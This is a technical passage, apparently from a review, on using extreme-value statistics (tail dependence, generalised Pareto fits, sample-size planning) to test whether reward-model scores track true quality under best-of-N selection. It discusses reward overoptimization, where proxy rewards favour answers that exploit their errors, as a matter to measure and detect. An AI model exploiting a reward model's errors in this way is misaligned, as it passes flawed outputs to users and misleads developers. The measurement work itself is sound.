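Their method first puts both scores on a scale with an exponential upper tail, where the top 1% starts at about 4.6 and the top 0.1% at about 6.9. For outputs whose proxy value y is above a high threshold, they assume

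gold value = a·y + y^b · Z,

where Z is a random residual that does not depend on y. The slope a describes how well quality keeps pace with the proxy score, and b describes how the spread of quality changes. If a = 1 and b = 0, the gold value keeps pace and λ is above 0. For positively related scores, any other combination means that λ is 0. Unrelated graders have a = b = 0.

Normal pairs with positive ρ have a = ρ² and b = 1/2. If ρ = 0.8, a is 0.64, so cutting the proxy share tenfold, say from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, cuts the typical gold share by a factor of about 10^0.64, or 4.4. Quality keeps improving, but more slowly than the proxy score.

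The model can also represent quality that falls as the proxy score rises. Heffernan and Tawn added a separate term for this case. *Extremal Characteristics of Conditional Models* (2022) describes a later version that uses a scale with two matching exponential tails. On this scale, the parameter a can range from −1 to 1, and negative values represent falling quality.

Fitting takes a few steps:

1. Convert both scores to the exponential scale and keep the outputs above the proxy threshold.
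2. Estimate a and b by regression, treating Z as normal for this step only.
3. Compute each output's residual, Z = (gold value − a·y)/y^b, and keep the residuals as the estimated distribution of Z.
4. Check that the residuals show no trend as y increases, and repeat the fit at other thresholds.

To predict best-of-N, a developer can draw the winner's proxy quantile from its known density N·u^(N−1), convert it to y, draw a residual, and convert the resulting gold value back to its original units. Averaging many draws estimates W(N), even for N larger than the pool, provided the winner is almost always above the threshold. This method requires only the distribution of gold given proxy. *Conditioning on an extreme component* (2008) studies a version in which only the conditioning variable must have a regular extreme-value tail, which is useful when the gold score has an awkward distribution.

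Heffernan and Tawn tested their conditional method on 200 simulated data sets of 5,000 pairs, using the top 10% of each. For normal pairs with ρ = 0.5, they estimated the level that both variables exceed with a given probability. A standard method that assumes dependence persists at the extremes overestimated this level by 28% for a probability of 1 in 10,000 and by 32% for 1 in 100 million. Because the scale is logarithmic, these errors overstate the chance of a joint extreme about 7-fold and 80-fold. The conditional method's median error was under 1% in both cases, though its 95% range at the rarer level ran from 25% too low to 12% too high.

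They also estimated the median of one variable when the other was in its top 1 in 5,000, which is close to what a best-of-N user wants to know. For the same normal pairs, the estimates were within about 22% of the true value in 95% of data sets. If the conditioning variable is the proxy score, the true median gold score is in about the top 2.7% of gold scores, and the estimates ranged from roughly the top 1.2% to the top 6%. Real applications often have less data than these data sets. *Data-driven modeling of multivariate stochastic trajectories* (2025) describes around a hundred observations as typical for fitting the model.

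One of their simulated data sets used the same asymmetric Gumbel copula as the example above, with a = 0.25, b = 0.9 and θ = 5. The fitted slope was 0.97 when they conditioned on the variable standing in for the gold score, and 0.11 when they conditioned on the one standing in for the proxy. The method thus picked up the asymmetry that λ misses. But both slopes should be 1 in the limit, since λ is 0.25. The second slope was far below 1 because about three quarters of the extreme proxy scores were unrelated to quality, and a single regression line has to average over those outputs and the excellent ones. A reward model that gives its top scores to both excellent answers and answers that exploit its errors would cause the same problem, so a developer should plot the residuals and look for two separate groups before trusting the slope.

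## What can peaks-over-threshold methods say about reward scores?

The methods so far replace scores with ranks or put them on a standard scale, which discards the original distances between them. A developer needs those distances to predict how high a best-of-N winner's proxy score will climb, and to find how quickly a proxy's large errors become rarer as they get larger, which the theorems about heavy-tailed error depend on. Peaks-over-threshold methods fit a curve to the amounts by which the highest scores exceed a threshold.

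### One curve for almost every tail

Choose a score threshold t and compute the excess Y = S − t for every output above it. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which Di Bernardino, Maume-Deschamps and Prieur (2011) extend to two variables in *Estimating Bivariate Tail*, gives the limiting distribution of these excesses as t rises. For nearly every continuous distribution in the textbooks, it is the generalised Pareto distribution,

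P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

which becomes e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ (xi) sets how the tail ends. If ξ is negative, no score can exceed t − σ/ξ. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with index 1/ξ. (Di Bernardino and colleagues write ξ with the opposite sign, so their heavy tails have negative values.)

The shape parameter describes the tail only coarsely. The last column of the table below shows what happens to the calibration curve Q when quality is bounded and the error is independent of quality.

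| Distribution of the error | ξ | σ as the threshold rises | Q(u) as u approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1 | Shrinks to 0 | Reaches the maximum |
| Normal | 0 | Shrinks slowly | Reaches the maximum |
| Laplace | 0 | Stays constant | Levels off |
| Lognormal | 0 | Grows | Returns to the mean |
| Student-t, ν degrees of freedom | 1/ν | Grows in proportion to the threshold | Returns to the mean |

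An error distribution with ξ = 0 is compatible with every outcome. In the likelihood argument of Gui and colleagues, attributing one more point of an output's score to quality leaves one less point to attribute to error. Under a generalised Pareto tail, this raises the log-likelihood of the error by (1 + ξ)/(σ + ξy) nats per point. When ξ = 0, the gain is 1/σ, so the outcome depends on whether σ shrinks or grows further into the tail.

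That trend is hard to see. For standard normal errors, the mean excess is 0.42 above the 95th percentile and 0.34 above the 99th. Even with 10,000 errors, the second figure has a standard error of 0.03, so the drop is barely detectable.

### Fitting the curve

Suppose a developer has 10,000 proxy scores for one prompt and sets t at the 95th percentile, which happens to be a score of 4.0. This leaves k = 500 excesses, y_1 to y_k. The developer then searches by computer for the σ and ξ that maximize the log-likelihood,

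−k · log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) · Σ log(1 + ξ·y_i/σ).

Say the answer is σ = 0.8 and ξ = −0.1. A quantile plot checks the fit. The developer sorts the excesses and plots the i-th smallest against the value that the fitted curve predicts for it,

(σ/ξ) · [(1 − i/(k+1))^(−ξ) − 1].

The points should lie along the diagonal. If they bend away at the upper end, the curve fits the largest values poorly, and those matter most. Another check is to refit at a higher threshold. If the curve holds above t, it also holds above t + w, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξw, so estimates of ξ at successive thresholds should agree apart from noise.

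Some scores fail these checks at every threshold tested. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored text from four language models by how improbable its words were under another model. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the generalised Pareto distribution for every model at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles. The theorem describes the limit as the threshold rises, and 30,000 texts per model were not enough to get close to that limit.

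When the fit is good and ξ is above −1/2, the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. In the example this is 0.9/√500, or 0.04, which gives a 95% interval for ξ from −0.18 to −0.02. Even this narrow interval leaves the highest possible score, t − σ/ξ, very uncertain. The score is 12 at the estimate and ranges from about 8.5 to 42 across the interval, even with σ held at 0.8.

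### The Hill estimator on raw scores

The Hill estimator, which earlier gave η from the smaller of each pair, also applies to a single column of scores:

ξ̂ = (1/k) · Σ log(S_(i) / S_(k+1)), for i from 1 to k,

where S_(1) is the highest score. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) notes that this is the maximum-likelihood estimate for data from an exact Pareto distribution. The logarithms are then exponential with mean ξ, so their average has a standard error of ξ/√k. At ξ = 0.25 and k = 500 that is 0.011, a fifth of the 0.056 for the generalised Pareto fit.

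The extra precision comes from assuming that the tail is a pure power law, P(S > s) = (k/n)·(s/t)^(−1/ξ). This is a generalised Pareto tail whose scale must equal ξ·t, and fixing the scale causes two problems with reward scores.

The first is that the estimate is always positive when the threshold score is positive, because every logarithm in the sum is positive. Light-tailed scores therefore look heavy-tailed. For scores with a standard exponential distribution, whose true ξ is 0, the estimate centers on 0.26 when the developer uses the top 5% of scores, 0.18 with the top 1% and 0.13 with the top 0.1%. With k = 500, the formula ξ/√k would put a margin of only 0.02 around the 0.26. Plotting the estimate against k, as Kwa and colleagues did for real reward models, helps somewhat. *Tail-adaptive Bayesian shrinkage* (2020) describes the usual practice of looking for a range of k where the estimate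 is roughly constant. In the plot for 500 exponential draws in *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values* (2017), the curve generally rises with k instead of leveling off.

Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate. For the top 5% of standard normal scores, the estimate is about 0.21. Adding 10 to every score lowers it to 0.03, and subtracting 1 instead raises it to 0.45. *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator* (2009) demonstrates such systematic errors on data that follow a power law apart from the shift. The problem is less serious for rainfall or insurance claims, where zero has a physical meaning. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, and its loss allows the zero to differ between prompts. Scores can also be negative, as most of RAMO's are on the grade-school math problems, and the formula doesn't work when the threshold score is negative.

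The PORT estimators, which *The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications) and a few personal* (2024) reviews, first subtract one of the sample's own ordered values from every score, so adding a constant to all the scores does not change the estimate. However, the PORT version of the Hill estimator is still an average of positive logarithms, so its estimate of ξ is positive even when the tail is light. The generalised Pareto fit avoids both problems because it uses only the excesses over the threshold and allows ξ to be zero or negative.

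### The tail of the error depends on how the scales are matched

No estimator can remove the effect of stretching one part of the scale more than another. Zhou's main experiment used a classifier that gives each text a probability of being toxic. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the estimates of ξ for the four language models ran from 0.91 to 1.21, which would indicate extremely heavy tails. Zhou then converted each probability p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)). With the threshold at the 99th percentile on this scale, the estimates ran from −0.18 to 0.00. The goodness-of-fit test had rejected three of the four earlier fits but accepted all four fits on the logit scale.

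Most of the texts had probabilities far below 1, where a probability is nearly the exponential of its logit, so an exponential tail in the logits looks like a power law in the probabilities. Close to 1, the probabilities bunch up below their maximum, and the tail looks bounded instead. For Mistral-Nemo, one of the four models, ξ on the probability scale was 1.21 at the 95th percentile and −1.01 at the 99th. Logits and probabilities rank the texts identically, so best-of-N would have picked the same texts on either scale. A grader that returns the probability that an answer is correct could produce the same artifacts.

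The theorems on overoptimization concern the error, S − R, so a developer must put both graders on a common scale before subtracting. Suppose that S = R + X, where X is normal and independent of quality, and that R has a power tail with index 3. The error S − R is then X, with ξ = 0. If the developer's gold scores come out 20% too small, the calculated error is

S − 0.8R = X + 0.2R,

which has a power tail with ξ = 1/3. A 20% mistake in scale has turned a harmless error into an apparently dangerous one.

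Dividing each column by its standard deviation does not solve this. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.8 and R has a standard deviation of 1, the standardized difference is 0.8S − R = 0.8X − 0.2R. The calculated error is now larger for worse outputs, although the true error, X, is unrelated to quality. A long lower tail of terrible answers therefore becomes a long upper tail of calculated error. Aouad and colleagues plotted all 8,192 gold scores for each of four prompts and found that they need not be normal, so it is not safe to assume that every tail will be light after rescaling, as it would be under a normal distribution.

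Rank-based measures such as χ(u) and η avoid this problem, as does the calibration curve, which doesn't require the two scores to share a scale. A developer who still wants the tail of S − R can estimate it under several plausible ways of matching the scales. If ξ is clearly positive under some and zero under others, the data are not enough to determine whether the error is heavy-tailed.

### Modeling both scores above their thresholds

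Fitting each column separately gives no information about whether high proxy scores and high gold scores belong to the same outputs. The oldest remedy is to join the two fitted tails with an extreme-value copula, which gives a joint distribution F(s, r) for high scores, and to fit everything by censored likelihood. With thresholds t_S and t_R, each output contributes one of four terms, which *Modeling All Exceedances Above a Threshold Using an Extremal Dependence Structure* (2008) writes out for river floods:

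| Output | Contribution to the likelihood |
|---|---|
| Above both thresholds | The joint density at (s, r) |
| Above the proxy threshold only | ∂F/∂s at (s, t_R) |
| Above the gold threshold only | ∂F/∂r at (t_S, r) |
| Below both thresholds | F(t_S, t_R) |

The method records a score below its threshold only as "below", so ordinary outputs cannot distort the fit. But an output with a high proxy score and a gold score below the threshold contributes the same amount to the fit whether it is mediocre or disastrous. The method therefore censors how bad these outputs are, which someone looking for overoptimization needs to know.

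Huser, Davison and Genton (2014), in *Likelihood estimators for multivariate extremes*, measured how censoring affects estimation error. They simulated 10,000 data sets of 10,000 pairs at each of many strengths of dependence, using a copula whose maxima approach the Gumbel family. With thresholds at the 90th to 98th percentiles, the censored likelihood had the smallest overall error. At the 99th percentile and above, methods that use the exact values of all pairs with at least one exceedance did slightly better when λ was above about 0.38. Every method overestimated the dependence, and did so more as the pairs came closer to independence. The overestimate would therefore be largest for a proxy with a weak link to quality at the extremes.

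A newer approach models the excesses directly. In *Multivariate peaks over thresholds models*, Rootzén, Segers and Wadsworth (2016) derive several representations of the multivariate generalised Pareto distribution, the limit for outputs that exceed at least one threshold. For two graders, one representation is easy to picture. Put both scores on an exponential scale, measured from the threshold. The higher of the two values is a standard exponential variable E. The other is E − D, where the gap D is random but independent of E. However extreme the leading score is, the other trails it by the same typical amount. If each grader is equally likely to lead, with the same distribution of gaps, then

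λ = 2m/(1 + m), where m is the average of e^(−D).

λ is 1 when the gap is always 0, and 0.54 when the gap is always 1. Because D does not grow with E, λ is above 0 by construction whenever gaps are finite.

Kiriliouk, Segers and colleagues (2016) give a procedure for this in *Peaks over thresholds modelling with multivariate generalized Pareto distributions*. They convert the data to the exponential scale by ranks, choose a threshold above which the estimate of χ(u) is roughly constant, and compare several families for the gaps. They then simplify the best family as far as the data allow and refit it together with the tails of the individual variables, so that the margins of error include the uncertainty in both. For 470 weeks of losses on four British bank stocks, they set the threshold at the 83rd percentile, which left 149 weeks with at least one exceedance. One parameter was enough to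 describe the dependence, and one shape parameter, ξ = 0.43 with a standard error of 0.08, was enough for all four stocks. For graders, one dependence parameter would usually be too few, because it treats the two graders symmetrically. *Parsimonious Factor Models for Asymmetric Dependence in Multivariate Extremes* (2025) develops models without that restriction.

Kiriliouk and colleagues limit their method to variables that remain dependent at the extremes, so a developer should test whether η could be 1 before using it. Di Bernardino and colleagues avoid this restriction. They estimate the probability that both variables fall below a given pair of high values by dividing the plane into regions, using a threshold for each variable. They count observations in the region below both thresholds. For the region above both, they combine a generalised Pareto fit for each variable with a rank-based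 estimate of the dependence, which is allowed to weaken at higher values. The parameter θ describes how fast the dependence weakens. It is 1 when λ is above 0 and 2 for unrelated variables, and it equals 1/η where both are defined. For wave heights and water levels in 828 storms off the Dutch coast, they estimated θ to be above 1, which agrees with the evidence of Draisma and colleagues that η is below 1 there.

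However, Di Bernardino and colleagues use the extreme-value approximation in the regions where only one variable is above its threshold, and they assume that the variables there are either dependent in the limit or fully independent. Overrated outputs lie in one of these regions. Heffernan and Tawn's conditional model suits these outputs better because it describes the whole range of gold scores that accompany a high proxy score.

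### Extrapolating the best-of-N proxy score

Most current work on the tails of reward scores uses only the proxy column, to predict the winning score for a large N from a small sample. With a generalised Pareto fit and N large enough that the winner almost always clears the threshold, the expected winning score is

t + (σ/ξ) · [(Nk/n)^ξ · Γ(1 − ξ) − 1],

where Γ is the gamma function and ξ must be below 1. For ξ = 0, it is t + σ·(log(Nk/n) + 0.577). With t = 4, σ = 0.8 and k/n = 0.05, as in the example above, the prediction depends on ξ as follows:

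| ξ | Expected winning score, N = 1,000 | Expected winning score, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| 0 | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 16.0 |

Researchers usually assume a form for the tail instead of estimating ξ. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates the distribution of the highest of N rewards with a Gumbel distribution, the limit for maxima when ξ = 0. In its simulations with normal rewards, the approximation was close from N = 32. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) instead assume that the upper tail resembles a normal distribution's, without assuming the rest does. Their method needs only the mean and standard deviation of the highest scores, which in their experiments were the top 10%. The top 10% of a normal distribution has a mean 1.755 standard deviations above the overall mean and a standard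 deviation 0.411 times the overall one. If a developer's top 10% has mean 6.0 and standard deviation 0.5, the matching normal distribution has standard deviation 0.5/0.411 = 1.22 and mean 6.0 − 1.755 × 1.22 = 3.87. The expected maximum of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24, so the predicted best-of-1000 score is 3.87 + 3.24 × 1.22, or 7.8.

If the upper tail of the scores is normal, as the method assumes, the error of a prediction from m samples grows only like √(log N/m), so a few hundred samples can be enough to predict for a much larger N. To support this assumption, Li and colleagues scored 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers to a contest math problem. A normal curve fitted to the top 20% of scores explained 99.6% and 99.9% of the variation in the quantile plots, compared with 98.5% and 97.1% for one fitted to all scores. Such high percentages are common in quantile plots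 even when the fit is imperfect, because both axes are sorted, and the few highest scores hardly affect them. If the tail is heavier than normal, the method will predict too low a score.

Li and colleagues used the predictions to decide which partial answers to finish. Their search generates several openings of 100 tokens, completes each a few times, and uses the rest of the sampling budget on the opening with the highest predicted maximum. With N = 1,000 on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, a small Llama model's total reward was 120.2 with this search, compared with 92.9 with best-of-N. These totals are sums of proxy scores, because the study treats the reward model as the standard of success and leaves its errors to future work.

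A fit to the proxy scores alone cannot predict the gold score. The two invented pools of eight could have identical proxy scores, and therefore identical tail fits, even though best-of-8 fails in one and succeeds in the other. The proxy score climbs steadily both when selection works and when it finds ever larger errors.

This matters more when the extrapolation is used for training. In a follow-up, *What should post-training optimize?*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) train a model for best-of-128 while drawing only 64 answers per prompt. They estimate the upper tail of the scores from those 64 and reinforce the top quarter of answers, giving more weight to answers further above the cutoff. On 250 test prompts, this method reached a best-of-128 proxy score of 13.7, compared with 12.1 for GRPO, a standard method that reinforces answers scoring above their group's average. It scored higher than GRPO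 on 78% of the prompts.

They also had a separate language model judge the selected answers. It chose those from the new method on 61% of the prompts, so part of the gain carried over to a judge that had no role in training. The smaller margin may mean that some of the rest of the gain was specific to the reward model, but the judge saw one selected answer per prompt, while the 78% is based on averages over many samples. The judge also compared two training methods at the same N, so the comparison doesn't show whether a larger N improves the answers from either.

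## How many scored outputs are needed?

The precision of a tail estimate depends mainly on k, the number of outputs above the threshold. With a threshold at the 99th percentile, 10,000 scored outputs give only 100 observations of the tail.

### Counting the outputs above the threshold

The estimate of χ(u) is the share of the proxy's k highest-scoring outputs that also clear the gold threshold. If those outputs are independent, the standard error is about

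√(χ(1 − χ)/k).

For χ = 0.3 and a standard error of 0.05, this gives k = 0.3 × 0.7/0.05² = 84. A developer would need 8,400 outputs at the 99th percentile and 84,000 at the 99.9th. The resulting 95% interval, from 0.2 to 0.4, rules out the possibility that the graders are unrelated but is too wide to show precisely how strong the coupling is. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many outputs.

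The shape parameter ξ of a generalised Pareto fit has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances. Near ξ = 0, a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.2 takes about 96 exceedances. Even that interval is wide for extrapolation, because in the earlier example a change of 0.2 in ξ nearly doubled the predicted best-of-100,000 proxy score.

A developer may also want to bound the share of high-scoring outputs that are decoupled, meaning their gold score is below some stated level, such as the average. If the true share is p, the chance that none of k exceedances is decoupled is (1 − p)^k, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/k. So if none of 100 exceedances is decoupled, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the share is below 3%.

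| Goal | k | n, 95th percentile | n, 99th percentile | n, 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ near 0.3, standard error 0.10 | 21 | 420 | 2,100 | 21,000 |
| χ near 0.3, standard error 0.05 | 84 | 1,680 | 8,400 | 84,000 |
| χ near 0.3, standard error 0.02 | 525 | 10,500 | 52,500 | 525,000 |
| ξ near 0, interval ±0.2 | 96 | 1,920 | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| ξ near 0, interval ±0.1 | 384 | 7,680 | 38,400 | 384,000 |
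| Decoupled share below 5%, none seen | 59 | 1,180 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| Decoupled share below 1%, none seen | 299 | 5,980 | 29,900 | 299,000 |

Testing whether λ is 0 takes more data, because the test relies on outputs that are extreme on both scores. For example, λ is 0 for the normal pair with ρ = 0.8. To detect this 80% of the time with the test of η = 1, a developer would need about 180 outputs above both 99th percentiles. Only 0.38% of outputs are above both, so the developer would have to score about 48,000.

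### What the variance formula changes

The binomial calculation treats the gold threshold as known, but in practice it comes from the ranks of the same outputs. The variance formula of Garcin and Nicolas, σ²(u)/(n(1 − u)²), takes this into account. If χ(u) has leveled off and the two graders play symmetrical roles, it simplifies far into the tail to

χ(1 − χ)(1 − χ/2)/k.

The extra factor makes the estimate slightly more precise. If a sample contains unusually many excellent outputs, the gold threshold rises too, which cancels part of the error. For χ = 0.3 and a standard error of 0.05, k falls from 84 to 72, and n at the 99th percentile falls from 8,400 to 7,200.

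Knowing both thresholds exactly, perhaps from a much larger earlier run, would not help. If a developer counted the outputs above both thresholds and divided by k, the expected number above the proxy threshold, the estimate would have a variance of about χ/k, and the developer would need a k of 120. *A note on nonparametric estimation of bivariate tail dependence* proves that rank-based estimators are asymptotically more efficient than those that use the known distributions.

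### Errors that more outputs do not remove

Garcin and Nicolas also simulated 100 samples in each setting. The table below gives the bias and root-mean-square error of the secant estimate of λ from the top 2% of outputs, which is only k = 10, 20 and 40 outputs at the three sample sizes.

| Data | True λ | Bias / error, n = 500 | Bias / error, n = 1,000 | Bias / error, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
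| Normal, ρ = 0 | 0 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Normal, ρ = 0.25 | 0 | 0.08 / 0.11 | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.08 |
| Normal, ρ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 / 0.20 | 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.17 / 0.18 |
| Normal, ρ = 0.75 | 0 | 0.35 / 0.38 | 0.36 / 0.37 | 0.36 / 0.37 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom, ρ = 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
| Survival Clayton, θ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 / 0.13 | 0.01 / 0.10 | −0.01 / 0.07 |
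| Gumbel, θ = 1.5 | 0.41 | −0.19 / 0.23 | −0.20 / 0.22 | −0.19 / 0.20 |

(The survival Clayton copula is a symmetric family with dependence in the upper tail.)

The paper's text gives the sample sizes as 500, 2,000 and 5,000, but its tables give 500, 1,000 and 2,000. The tables are probably right, because the spread of the estimates roughly halves between the smallest and largest samples, as it should if the sample size rises fourfold. At the tables' sample sizes, the simplified variance formula also predicts standard errors of 0.14, 0.10 and 0.07 for the survival Clayton data, close to the simulated values of 0.13, 0.10 and 0.07.

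The Gumbel results probably contain a mistake, so they are a poor basis for planning. The paper's own formula gives a bias of about +0.01 for the top 2%, not −0.19. Even fitting the correct copula by maximum likelihood missed the true λ by about 0.10 at every sample size.

More outputs reduced the error for the Student-t and survival Clayton data. For normal data with ρ = 0.75, quadrupling the sample left the error almost unchanged, because nearly all of it was bias. The true λ for this pair is 0, but the estimates were centered near 0.36, which is roughly χ(0.98). Two rules that choose the threshold automatically, by minimizing the estimated error, did even worse on these data, with biases of 0.47 and 0.48 at n = 2,000. The same rules roughly halved the error for the survival Clayton data at n = 500, where including more of the outputs in the estimate did no harm.

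Raising the threshold as n grows removes the bias in theory, but for correlated normal scores the bias shrinks extremely slowly. With ρ = 0.8, χ(u) is still 0.10 when the threshold keeps only the top one in a million outputs. Estimating χ(u) at that threshold with a standard error of 0.05 takes 36 outputs above it, which requires scoring 36 million.

Hydrologists face the same problem with much smaller samples, usually 50 to 100 pairs. Serinaldi, Bárdossy and Kilsby (2014), in *Upper tail dependence in rainfall extremes*, simulated 1,000 samples of 1,000 pairs at each of 20 strengths of correlation. For normal data, a threshold-based estimator correctly returned 0 only when Kendall's τ was below 0.15 (a correlation of about 0.23). The CFG estimator was even less informative, because it returned roughly the λ of an extreme-value copula with the same Kendall's τ, whichever copula had generated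 the data. With samples of 75 pairs, both bias and uncertainty were worse.

The numbers in the planning table are therefore safe for χ(u) at a stated threshold, but not for λ.

### More prompts or more candidates per prompt?

The calculations so far assume independent outputs, which answers to the same prompt usually are not. If each prompt contributes m exceedances, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two exceedances from the same prompt, the effective number of exceedances is

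k / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. The earlier example of 50 prompts with 40 candidates each had two exceedances per prompt and 38 joint exceedances among 100. Both outputs were joint exceedances for 14 of the 50 prompts, or 28%. If the two were independent, this would happen for 0.38², or 14.4%, and if they always agreed, for 38%. So

r = (0.28 − 0.144)/(0.38 − 0.144) = 0.576.

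The design effect is 1.576, so 100 exceedances are equivalent to about 63 independent ones. The resulting 95% interval is 0.26 to 0.50, the same interval that resampling whole prompts gives.

Suppose the developer can now afford 20,000 outputs and r stays the same. Every design in this table has 1,000 outputs in the proxy's top 5%:

| Prompts | Candidates per prompt | Exceedances per prompt | Design effect | Effective exceedances |
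|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 20 | 11.9 | 84 |
| 100 | 200 | 10 | 6.2 | 162 |
| 200 | 100 | 5 | 3.3 | 303 |
| 500 | 40 | 2 | 1.6 | 635 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Ten times as many candidates for the original 50 prompts would raise the effective number only from 63 to 84, and adding more could never raise it above 50/0.576, or about 87. Ten times as many prompts would raise it to 635. When no decoupled output appears, counting outputs for the same prompt as independent can also make the upper bound too low. If those outputs always agreed, 100 exceedances from 50 prompts would count as 50, and the upper bound would be 6% instead of 3%.

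This favors many prompts, but the number of candidates, K, limits how far into each prompt's tail the developer can measure. A pool of 20 can't show how outputs rank within a prompt's top 1%. It also gives a biased estimate of χ(0.95). With one exceedance per prompt, a joint exceedance means that the same output has the highest proxy and gold scores in its pool. For the Gumbel copula with θ = 2, this happens with probability 0.525 in pools of 20, although χ(0.95) is 0.60. Several exceedances per prompt reduce this bias.

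For best-of-N, the top m of K answers to a prompt mostly reflect what happens near N = K/m. Gui and colleagues note, for example, that the top 4 of 32 answers correspond to N ≈ 8. It is reasonable to set K at a few times the largest N of interest and use the rest of the budget for more prompts. For N = 64, K = 256 reduces the highest-ranked answer's weight in the estimate to 1/4.

Even large experiments can be too small to detect minor declines. With 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, Gui and colleagues found that for one reward model, accuracy dropped by 0.5 percentage points between its peak and N = 256, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.7 points. If the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, just excluding zero would require about 11 times as many problems, or 5,500.

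### Grading only some of the outputs

Proxy scores cost little, but gold scores may require people or a much larger model. A two-stage design reduces the cost of gold scoring. The developer scores every output with the proxy, then gold-grades all the outputs above the proxy threshold and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is necessary because χ(0.99) depends on the gold score's 99th percentile among all outputs, which cannot be estimated from the outputs above the threshold alone.

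Suppose the developer has 10,000 independent outputs for one prompt and grades the 100 with the highest proxy scores, plus 900 chosen at random from the other 9,900. Each graded output gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of being graded. The weight is 1 for the top 100 and 9,900/900 = 11 for the others.

To find the gold threshold, the developer lowers a cutoff on the gold scale until the weighted number of outputs above it reaches 100, which is 1% of the total. Suppose 34 of the top 100 and 6 of the 900 have gold scores above 8.0. Each of the 900 has a weight of 11, so the weighted number is 34 + 6 × 11 = 100 and the threshold is 8.0. The estimate of χ(0.99) is then 34/100, or 0.34.

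The random sample adds uncertainty about where the gold threshold lies. With w for the weight of the sampled outputs, and under the same assumptions as before, the variance becomes approximately

[χ(1 − χ)(1 − χ/2) + (χ²/4)(1 − χ)(w − 1)] / k.

Here the standard error is 0.061, compared with 0.043 if the developer had graded all 10,000 outputs. A developer who graded every scored output would need about 4,900 outputs to reach 0.061. The two-stage design reaches the same precision with 1,000 gold grades, about 80% fewer, but needs about twice as many proxy scores.

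The formula is only a rough guide in this example because six sampled outputs largely determine the threshold. Sampling more outputs from just below the proxy threshold should help if excellent outputs are more common there. Each output's weight must still be 1 divided by its chance of selection.

The saving is larger for the tail excess, which requires the overall mean of the gold score but no rare quantile. With the top 100 outputs and a random 400 of the rest, its standard error is about

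s · √(1/100 + 1/400) = 0.112s,

where s is the standard deviation of the gold scores, assumed to be the same in both groups. Grading all 10,000 would only reduce this to about 0.10s.

Best-of-N needs even fewer grades from the lower ranks. For N = 100, the highest-scoring 5% of the pool has 99.4% of the weight in the estimate. Grading those 500 outputs and ignoring the others leaves an error of at most 0.6% of the gold score's range, apart from sampling noise.

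### Defects too rare to show up

All these calculations concern outputs above a threshold that the data reach. A proxy may also have a defect further up. Gui and colleagues consider two calibration curves that are identical except in the top fraction δ of the proxy ranking. The defect can affect best-of-N only if at least one of the N draws lands in that fraction, so the two best-of-N values differ by at most

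(1 − (1 − δ)^N) × the range of the gold score,

which is never more than N·δ times the range. For δ = 0.001 and N = 32, the difference is at most 3.2% of the range.

If the gold score is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, such a defect could lower best-of-32 accuracy by up to 3.2 percentage points. It could easily go unnoticed, because the standard error of that accuracy can be as high as 2.2 points with 500 prompts and 32 answers each, and the developer has no defect-free curve for comparison. The same defect could lower best-of-1,000 accuracy by 63 points.

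A larger pool tests further up the ranking, but a rising best-of-N curve cannot rule out a later fall, however large the pool. Gui and colleagues prove that for any calibration curve, pool size K and tolerance, another calibration curve exists whose best-of-N values stay within that tolerance of the first curve's up to N = K but eventually return to the level of a random pick.

The mixture described earlier, normal errors with a small heavy-tailed component, can produce this pattern. Halving the heavy-tailed component's share doubles the range of N over which the bound guarantees that the component's effect stays below a given size.

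The 8,400 outputs that were enough to estimate χ(0.99) can easily miss a defect. If they all answer one prompt and the proxy's top 1 in 10,000 outputs for that prompt are worthless, there is a 43% chance that the sample contains none of those top outputs. Best-of-10,000 would return one 63% of the time.

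## How does the choice of threshold change the finding?

The conclusion can reverse if the threshold is so low that the sample of extremes includes ordinary outputs, or so high that too few outputs remain to measure whether proxy reward and true quality stay coupled.

The normal pair with ρ = 0.8 is a good test because its λ is exactly 0. Suppose a developer simulates 5,000 outputs from it. The last column below, calculated from the variance formula for ranks, gives the range that would contain the estimate of χ(u) in about 95% of such simulations.

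| Threshold | Outputs above it | True χ(u) | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 500 | 0.56 | 0.53 to 0.60 |
| 95th percentile | 250 | 0.49 | 0.44 to 0.55 |
| 99th percentile | 50 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| 99.9th percentile | 5 | 0.26 | 0 to 0.6 |

At the 90th percentile, more than half of the proxy's top outputs are also top by gold score, and the interval is narrow. A developer could mistake this for permanent coupling. At the 99.9th percentile, the proxy's top group has only five outputs, so the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.2. In about one simulation in five, none of the five is also top by gold score, which looks like complete decoupling. In about one in ten, at least three are, which looks as strong as the result at the 90th percentile.

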